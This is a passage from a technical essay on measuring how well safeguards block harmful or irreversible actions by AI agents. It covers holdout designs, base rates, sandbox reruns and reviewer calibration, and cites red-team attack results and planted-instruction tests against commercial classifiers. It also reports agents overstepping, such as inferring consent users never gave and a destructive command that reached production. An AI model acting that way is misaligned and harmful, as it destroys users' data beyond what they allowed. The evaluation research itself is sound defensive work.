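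Fixing a safeguard can also create new openings. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, Apollo Research tried attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A shop can't tell from small frauds how hard someone would look for such openings if they had much more to gain.

### The mix of cases

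Even if the safeguard were equally accurate on refunds and deletions, the share of its flags that are correct could differ greatly. Write b for the share of proposed actions that are harmful, r for the share of harmful actions that the safeguard flags, and f for the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged actions that are harmful is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The values for r and f come from Anthropic's reported results for its classifier, which caught 83% of real cases of overreach and mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

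| Harmful actions among those proposed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. If one refund in 100 is fraudulent and one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake, most of the shop's refund flags would be right, but nearly all of its deletion flags would be wrong.

Deployers rarely know b for severe actions because, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found, real cases are scarce.

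Different causes of harm create a similar problem. Suppose the shop sorts its flags by whether the requester may be lying or the agent may have picked the wrong record, and that 5% of the lying flags and 30% of the wrong-record flags are correct for both refunds and deletions.

| | Refunds | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for possible lying (5% harmful) | 80% | 10% |
| Flags for a possible wrong record (30% harmful) | 20% | 90% |
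| Share of all flags that are harmful | 10% | 27.5% |

The shop can correct for this because it can see why the safeguard flagged each blocked deletion. Weighting the rate for each cause by how common that cause is among deletions gives 27.5% instead of 10%. But the correction assumes that a flag for the wrong record is right equally often for refunds and deletions, and the evidence on accuracy and agents' behaviour gives little reason to believe that.

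### Minor and fatal accidents

Workplace safety researchers have argued for decades over whether small accidents can be used to predict and prevent large ones. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, working from insurance records, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor injuries would reduce deaths in proportion. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio against them.

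Even a correct ratio wouldn't justify that conclusion. If most minor injuries are cuts and most deaths are falls, better gloves would reduce minor injuries but prevent almost no deaths.

US construction figures suggest that fewer nonfatal injuries do not always mean fewer deaths. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024) shows that the rate of nonfatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the rate of deaths levelled off. In *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, Krause (2010) found in data from several companies that about 80% of less serious injuries had little potential to be serious.

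In the construction study, safety experts reviewed accidents without knowing how badly anyone was hurt, and looked for seven possible warning signs. Two were more common in serious accidents than in minor ones: the lack of a direct control (a safeguard that works even if a worker makes a mistake) and a work plan that was absent or ignored. Human factors made no significant difference. Near misses that could have been serious had the same warning signs as serious accidents.

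Part of the last result follows from the definitions. The study counted an event as a potentially serious near miss only if it released a lot of energy and a direct control was missing, so the missing control was bound to appear in both groups. The result for work plans doesn't have this problem.

The study also cites contrary evidence from Bellamy (2015), who compared fatal and serious nonfatal accidents involving the same kind of hazard and found the same causes in different proportions. In explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the nonfatal ones. A safety manager who looked only at the nonfatal accidents could have discovered the ventilation problem but would have underestimated its part in the deaths. The computer tasks in *SEAM* similarly showed a shared weakness at different rates.

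Yorio and Moore (2018) ran the largest test of Heinrich's idea cited here, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. They followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's less serious incidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. The odds ratios below show how much one more incident multiplies the odds of a death, so 1.10 means 10% higher odds. The adjusted figures account for the hours worked at the mine and for the other kinds of incident.

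| One more incident of this kind | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Less serious reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before adjustment, every kind of incident predicted deaths, in large part because mines with more working hours have more incidents and more deaths. After adjustment, disabling injuries and events without injury still predicted deaths, but ordinary injuries did not.

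Events in which nobody was hurt predict deaths better than injuries do. The events that US mines have to report include roof falls, explosions, fires and failures of hoisting equipment, any of which could have killed someone. For predicting deaths, the harm an incident could have caused seems to matter more than the harm it did cause, although the effect is small, at 2% per event.

A capped holdout collects minor failures and excludes severe ones, which counts against using it to learn about disasters. The closest thing the deployer has to a severe failure is a blocked command that could have wiped a production database, and it has to study that command without letting it run.

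When the same code handles an $80 refund and an $80,000 one, a software agent can make the same mistake with both. Small errors may therefore be a better guide to large ones than they are in a mine, where cut fingers and roof falls come from different physical hazards.

### Which of two safeguards is better

If a deployer only wants to choose between two safeguards, low-stakes results need only predict which one works better on severe actions, not how much harm either prevents.

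A comparison between two safeguards carries over to irreversible actions when one blocks everything the other blocks, because it then can't miss more harm. Anthropic's classifier is an example. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reviews those and clears some of them. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases of overreach and 1.8% of the synthetic leaks, while the two stages together missed 17% and 5.7%. Because the second stage can only clear flags, the filter alone will never miss more than the full system on any kind of action. A stricter safeguard also blocks at least as many harmless actions, and whether that is worthwhile depends on harm rates, which don't carry over so easily.

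Two safeguards can rank differently on low-stakes and irreversible actions when each catches things the other misses. Suppose safeguard A catches 90% of fraudulent refunds and 60% of harmful deletions, while B catches 80% and 85%. A test on refunds would favour A, even though B catches more of the harmful deletions.

In the game experiment, Gemini cooperated more than Grok at one scale and less at another, since Grok's lowest cooperation rate was below Gemini's lowest and its highest was above Gemini's highest. This reversal was between agents rather than safeguards, but reviewing agents are language models too, so a deployer shouldn't assume that their ranking stays the same at every scale.

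Comparing whole products may not show whose safeguards are better. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 720 attacks against each of several setups, using planted instructions that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

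With the safeguards turned off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's classifier therefore had very few successful attacks left to stop, while OpenAI's sandbox and reviewer together cut them by about 69%. The test shows which product resisted the attacks better, but not which safeguard would do better with the same agent. Anyone comparing two safeguards should run both on the same proposed actions.

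A comparison of safeguards should look at which harms each one misses, because counting misses alone can favor the wrong safeguard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that occasionally misnames folders with one that has twice permanently deleted shared documents, and argues that the first may be preferable even if it makes more mistakes. Similarly, a safeguard that misses more reversible errors may be preferable to one that misses fewer errors but lets irreversible ones through.

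### Faults in the pipeline

Suppose the shop's safeguard looks up the age of each customer's account, and a software fault returns zero whenever the lookup is slow. Long-standing customers then look new, and the safeguard flags their refunds. In the holdout, an engineer would see a group of passed refunds with an account age of zero and almost no fraud, and could trace the cause.

If the shop uses the same lookup when deciding whether to let an agent close an account, the fault affects those decisions too. The shop can read the code to see that refunds and account closures both use the lookup, so it doesn't have to assume they are alike.

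Finding no faults in checks on low-stakes actions doesn't show that the checks on irreversible actions work. If a holdout finds no faults in refund checks, the shop learns nothing about code that refunds never use, such as a check on whether a database credential works in production. The more of the pipeline the two kinds of action share, the more the shop can learn about one from the other.

A holdout won't reveal faults that appear only in actions the safeguard allows. One such fault is the tendency of Anthropic's classifier, described in the previous section, to infer consent that the user never gave. That mistake probably also occurs with trivial actions, as when a user says "tidy up my drafts" and loses a scratch file. Such cases are much easier to collect than ones in which someone loses a project's history. Anthropic says that it has tried to correct the mistake by changing the classifier's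 instructions, but that every change so far did more harm than good. A large collection of harmless examples might help it test new fixes.

### Harm rates and money saved

The shop can check whether the rate of harm depends on the refund amount, but only within its own small range of amounts. Suppose it divides its 1,890 passed refunds into two equal groups, one averaging $20 and the other $60. In the first group 76 were harmful, or 8%, and in the second 113 were, or 12%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 7 percentage points, so the rate probably rises with the amount.

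Suppose the shop now wants the rate for actions that put $20,000 at stake.

| Assumption about the trend | Estimated harm rate at $20,000 |
|---|---|
| It levels off at $60 | 12% |
| It rises by 4 points each time the amount triples | About 33% |
| It rises by 4 points for every extra $40 | More than 2,000% |

The last estimate is impossible, but all three assumptions fit the shop's two groups equally well. Finding no difference between $20 and $60 wouldn't show what happens at $20,000, which is over 300 times the larger amount. The calculation also treats a $20,000 deletion as if it were just a very large refund.

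The amount saved is even less likely to carry over. The average loss per harmful refund is only $40 partly because the shop excluded every action that could cost more than $100. To estimate what its safeguard saves by blocking deletions, the shop would need both the harm rate and the average loss for deletions, and the holdout measures neither.

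## Studying actions that may never be passed through

The shop's safeguard blocks 280 ineligible actions a day, and the holdout provides no data on what any of them would have done. The shop can still study these actions with other methods, and it can use the refund outcomes to help judge how far to trust each method.

### Assuming that harm changes gradually

Worst-case bounds on blocked deletions are very wide because they allow any harm rate at all. Khan and colleagues narrow such bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Write μ(s) for the share of flagged actions of severity s that would do harm if they ran, and L for the most that this share can change per step of severity. The assumption is that

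|μ(s) − μ(t)| ≤ L × |s − t|

for any two severities s and t.

Suppose the shop rates severity from 0 to 10, 10% of its passed actions at severity 3 prove harmful, and L is 5 percentage points. Severity 8 is five steps away, so the harm rate there can differ from 10% by at most 25 points. Since a rate can't be negative, it lies between 0% and 35%.

The 10% comes from the holdout, but the width of the range depends on L. If L were 2 points, the range would be 0 to 20%, and if it were 10 points, the range would be 0 to 60%. Passing through more refunds would make the 10% estimate more precise, but it would not narrow the 25 points on either side.

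The holdout can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. If 4% of actions are harmful at severity 2 and 10% at severity 3, L must be at least 6 points. But if the rate is 10% at severities 1, 2 and 3, it could still jump at severity 4, where the holdout ran no actions.

Even rejecting a bad limit can take a lot of data. When Khan and colleagues drew repeated samples from a yeast dataset, a limit that was probably too small fitted 99.5% of the samples of 5,000 cases, but only 10.6% of the samples of 10,000. Their cases had eight features, so a shop with a single severity scale might need fewer. Still, 1,890 passes may be too few to detect a moderately wrong limit.

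Khan and colleagues advise working backwards from the decision instead of choosing L first. Suppose the shop wants to keep blocking actions of severity 8 if at least 2% of them would do harm. The bounds guarantee a rate of at least 2% only if the rate can fall by no more than 8 points over five steps, so L must be at most 1.6 points per step. The shop can then debate whether an L that low is believable.

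One could also assume that the harm rate never falls as severity rises, which would raise the lower bound from 0 to 10%. Khan and colleagues suggest assumptions of this kind for medical risk scores. Such assumptions are less convincing for agents, since some agents guess less often when they can't undo an action.

A threshold can break the assumption of gradual change. Suppose a company keeps three copies of each database and still needs 60% of its databases. Deleting one or two copies does almost no harm, because the company can restore the data from a remaining copy. Deleting the last copy does harm in 60% of cases. An L of 60 points per step would allow for that jump, but it would also allow any rate from 0 to 100% at severity 8.

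If the shop recorded "no other backup" as a separate feature instead of a step in severity, it would have no data on deletions without a backup, because the second condition requires every deletion in the holdout to have one.

### Rerunning blocked actions from a saved state

A sandbox lets the deployer run actions that would be too dangerous on its real systems. Zhao and colleagues showed how accurate this can be when they used reruns to fill the gaps in their log of 7,200 episodes. They started each rerun just before the first call that a retry gate would have refused, told the agent about the refusal, and let it continue with the gate active.

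| | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that needed a rerun | 1,032 (14%) | 2,929 (41%) |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Both predictions fell within the error margin of 1.5 percentage points that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance. In all four of their comparisons between reruns and live runs, which included two other agents, harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher in the live runs. Four comparisons are too few to establish that reruns underestimate harm, but a deployer should allow for that possibility.

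The reruns took 31,706 agent calls. That is 15% of the calls needed to run both gates live on every task, and about half the calls needed for a smaller live test just big enough to reach the right decisions reliably. The rerun count excludes the 102,779 calls used to produce the original log. Without an existing log, the smaller live test would have taken about 47% as many calls as the log and reruns together.

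These reruns estimate what an agent does after a refusal, which the shop can already observe for deletions because its safeguard refuses them. To learn what a deletion would have done, the shop has to do the reverse and let the deletion run on a copy of its systems restored to the moment of the block.

Such a rerun can show which tables disappear, which services stop and whether a backup survives. In the PocketOS accident, a copy that included the storage volume and the token's real permissions would have shown that the command reached production. A copy of the staging environment alone would have missed this, because it would have repeated the agent's false assumption.

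Faithful copies are hard to make. Zhao and colleagues checked only that the sandbox's files matched, and an earlier version of their procedure failed all ten checks when it restored states from later in an episode. Their main results could tolerate some error because most episodes' outcomes were already known from the log. For the stricter gate, about 39% of episodes depended on what happened after a refusal, and the predicted harm was 9.2 points below the 25% limit for approving a gate. Enough reruns could still have settled the decision unless restored runs differed from live ones by about 23 points or more. With blocked deletions, every case depends on the sandbox, so a 5-point error in its harm rate would put the answer off by 5 points.

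Even a perfect copy would leave out the people who use the data. To find out how much harm the sandbox misses as a result, the shop can also use it to rerun the file edits it passed through. If the sandbox predicts harm from 4% of them and 10% turn out to be harmful, it is missing more than half of the harmful edits, even among small ones.

### Stopping just before the final step

If the safeguard stops an agent as soon as it opens the page for closing customers' accounts, the shop doesn't learn which account the agent would have closed, or whether it would have cancelled at the confirmation page. The shop could learn both by letting the agent prepare the closure and blocking only the request that carries it out.

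*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. For each task, a person first completed the steps and identified the request that would commit the result, such as the one that places an order. Agents then worked on the real site until they sent a matching request, and software recorded its contents and blocked it before it reached the site. In a check using people's attempts at the 153 tasks, the software caught the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation.

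The method is safe only if nothing before the final request does lasting harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out tasks with several irreversible steps, along with changes to account settings that they couldn't contain. A shop would need the same caution, because when an agent attaches a customer's file to a form on an outside company's site, the site may receive the file before the agent presses "submit".

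Suppose the safeguard flags 100 account closures and the shop lets the agent prepare each one. The agent abandons 30 at the confirmation page, selects the wrong customer in 20 and selects the right one in 50. The shop knows that at least 20 closures would have been mistakes, and that counting all 100 flags as threatened closures would have overstated the number. It doesn't know how much harm the mistakes would have done. It could ask the 20 customers what they would have lost, although people may be bad at estimating a loss that didn't happen.

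The software should tell the agent that the request was refused. If it falsely reports success, the agent may tell a customer who did want the account closed that it has been closed.

The holdout can show how often an inspector misses harm in an action that has been prepared but not run. Before each random draw, someone could inspect the prepared refund and record whether it looks correct. If 6% of the refunds that looked correct and ran turn out to be harmful, inspecting prepared account closures will probably miss some harmful ones too.

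### Planting dangerous cases

Real attempts at disastrous actions are rare, so developers write test cases, like the dangerous command planted in the study of 1,053 paid testers. The deployer knows the right answer to a planted case, however severe, and can run it without risk because the dangerous action has no real effect.

A safeguard that blocks everything would catch every planted danger, so each dangerous case needs a harmless version. For the spa booking in *SEAM*, Zhou and colleagues made the harmless version by changing only the hot tub's temperature, from 40°C to 32°C. A reviewer that blocks both bookings hasn't recognised the danger. Zhou and colleagues also scored each run from the website's records, so no model had to judge whether the agent had done harm.

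How a case presents the danger can matter more than how severe the danger is. When Zhou and colleagues added one sentence spelling out the conflict to the user's instruction, the rate at which general-purpose open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action fell from as much as 91.6% to at most 22.0%. A deployer that writes similarly obvious test cases could easily make its safeguard look better than it is.

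In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found a similar problem with safeguards. They asked several models to label 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model was right 79.9% of the time overall, and 83.8% on proposals from a model told to write unsafe ones. Its accuracy fell to 50% on 58 actions from runs in which the researchers had hidden a hazard in an ordinary task. In one such task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and a shortcut deletes other browsing history too.

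When that model then supervised an agent on 45 tasks with hidden hazards, unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. Another safeguard scored 84% on the benchmark its developers released with it but 58% on this one.

The shop can use the holdout to check whether its planted cases are realistic. Suppose it plants 500 fraudulent refund requests and the safeguard catches 95% of them. From the holdout, the shop estimates that the safeguard also flagged 3,780 real harmful refunds in 90 days. If checks on the refunds the safeguard allowed point to another 945 harmful ones, its recall on real cases is 3,780 out of 4,725, or 80%. That is lower than the 95% for planted cases, so the planted cases are too easy.

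Tests can also overstate a classifier's miss rate. Anthropic cautions that its classifier's 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks is not its miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Planted cases cannot show how often agents propose dangerous deletions, because the deployer decides how many to plant.

### Asking experts to review blocked actions

Experts can review the deletions the safeguard actually blocked, so they see the real mix of cases. They can also agree closely when they have all the facts. Two annotators independently judged a sample of 36 of the rules behind Zhou and colleagues' tasks. They would have declined the harmful versions in all 144 judgements and completed the harmless ones in 71 of 72.

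Reviews of real tools can be much less orderly. Waghmare and Sufi planned to measure agreement among three people, but only Sufi's AI-assisted review went ahead. In one case, the AI proposed rating a browser's search tool as having no effect, missing an option that lets the tool write its results to a file.

The shop should have two people judge each blocked deletion without seeing the safeguard's score or each other's answers. It should mix in deletions the safeguard allowed, so the reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious. The reviewers should also be able to check for backups and ask the owner whether anyone still needs the data.

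That extra information is essential. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave their human annotators exactly what the safeguards saw. This makes the comparison fair, but annotators and safeguards will both miss a danger that isn't visible on the screen.

### Using the holdout to correct the other methods

Even a careful reviewer can only predict what a blocked deletion would have done. The holdout can measure how wrong such predictions are, at least for refunds, and perhaps help correct them for deletions. Researchers in robotics and medicine have used similar designs, but no one appears to have tried this with agents' blocked actions, so what follows is a proposal.

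*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method from robotics in which researchers simulate a robot in many environments, run real trials in a few chosen at random, and use the differences between the real and simulated results to correct the simulated average. The correction is valid because the real trials are a random sample of the environments under study, and no such sample exists for blocked deletions.

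A medical design comes closer to the shop's problem. In *Transportability without positivity* (2023), Zivich, Edwards and colleagues wanted to apply a trial's results to a population that included people the trial's entry criteria had excluded. They used trial data for people eligible for the trial and a simulation model for the rest. This worked in their tests when they chose the simulation model carefully. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) extends the approach to exclusions based on a continuous measurement, and severity could be such a measurement.

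The shop could proceed in four steps.

1. Reviewers judge a random sample of flagged actions, both eligible and ineligible, before any draw.
2. The random draw lets some of the eligible actions run.
3. The shop compares the reviewers' verdicts on those actions with what happened.
4. It uses the measured error to correct their verdicts on ineligible actions.

Suppose the reviewers judged all 1,890 passed refunds in advance, with these results.

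| | Turned out harmful | Turned out harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged harmful | 151 | 151 | 302 |
| Judged harmless | 38 | 1,550 | 1,588 |
| Total | 189 | 1,701 | 1,890 |

They called 16% of the refunds harmful, but only 10% were. They identified 80% of the harmful refunds and also called 9% of the harmless ones harmful.

The same reviewers then judge 30% of the blocked deletions harmful. How much the shop should correct this figure depends on which part of the reviewers' error stays the same.

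| What stays the same for deletions | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| Reviewers overestimate by 6 percentage points | 24% |
| Reviewers overestimate by a factor of 1.6 | 19% |
| Reviewers recognise 80% of harmful cases and condemn 9% of harmless ones | 30% |

The 30% in the bottom row comes from the formula

(v − f) / (r − f),

where v is the share judged harmful, r the share of harmful cases that the reviewers recognise and f the share of harmless cases that they condemn. All three corrections give exactly the right answer for refunds, so the holdout can't show which one to use for deletions.

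Fixed error rates are the most natural assumption if deletions differ from refunds only in how often they are harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise assumes that a language model's error rates in grading other models' answers stay fixed as the share of correct answers varies.

### When the error grows with severity

Reviewers can't be blind to severity, because they can see whether they are judging a database deletion or an $80 refund. If this makes them cautious, so that they label 25% of harmless deletions as harmful instead of 9%, the true harm rate is only 9% when they label 30% of all deletions as harmful. If they instead recognise only 60% of harmful deletions, because the consequences are harder to foresee, the true rate is 41%.

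A sandbox's error probably grows too, because the harm it misses depends on people outside the computer, and far more people rely on a production database than on a single file. At PocketOS, the victims included rental customers who had never used its software.

*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) showed that, under certain assumptions, a small experiment can correct a larger biased dataset even when the two don't fully overlap. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) later proved that this approach has limits. An experiment can expose bias in the other data, but in general it can't rule bias out, and researchers can't use it to remove the bias without assuming something about how smoothly the correction varies.

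If the reviewers do badly on refunds, the shop has good reason to doubt them on deletions too. Good results on refunds are less informative, because the reviewers could still be wrong about deletions.

The shop is therefore assuming gradual change again, but in the reviewers' error instead of the harm rate. This can be more reasonable. A reviewer who sees that an agent is about to delete the last backup will expect more harm, so the harm rate can jump without the error jumping too.

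In the severity 3 example, the reviewers overestimate the harm rate by 6 percentage points. If they judge 30% of actions at severity 8 harmful, and their error can change by at most 2 points per severity step, then their error at severity 8 lies between an underestimate of 4 points and an overestimate of 16. The true harm rate is then between 14% and 34%, which is clearly narrower than the 0 to 35% range obtained without reviewers. If their error can change by 5 points per step, the range is 0 to 49%, so their judgments do not narrow the range obtained without them.

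The shop can look for signs that the error grows in several ways:

- **Compare small and larger refunds.** If the reviewers are much less accurate at $60 than at $20, the shop shouldn't trust a correction at $20,000. Equal accuracy at $20 and $60 would be only weakly reassuring.
- **Change the amount in the same case.** Suppose an agent may have picked the wrong customer. Half the reviewers see a $60 refund and half see $6,000, with every other detail the same. The amount has no bearing on which customer is the right one, so a difference in their answers to that question would show that the stakes affect their judgement.
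- **Plant severe cases among the real ones.** These have known answers, so the shop can measure r and f directly at severity 8. The refund results give it some idea of how planted cases differ from real ones.
- **Use severe actions that the safeguard allowed.** Some database deletions run because the safeguard considers them safe. Reviewers can judge these from the log without knowing the outcome. Few will be harmful, so the comparison will say more about f than about r.

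The last two checks are the most useful because they cover severities that the holdout can't. Neither uses flagged deletions that ran, though, so both still require some extrapolation.

The shop also has to repeat the calibration when it changes the agent's model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a new model can respond to the same prompts in a different style, which may change how a judge errs. The method therefore checks the judge's average error separately for each model. If the check fails, researchers must recalibrate the judge or make no claim about how well the model performs. The shop can follow this rule for refunds, but it can't run the check for flagged deletions because the check requires real outcomes.

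Reweighting the refunds to resemble deletions wouldn't avoid the problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that reweighting a judge's results also requires overlap. The shop should therefore publish a range for deletions and the assumption behind it, such as "14% to 34%, if the reviewers' error changes by no more than 2 points per step".
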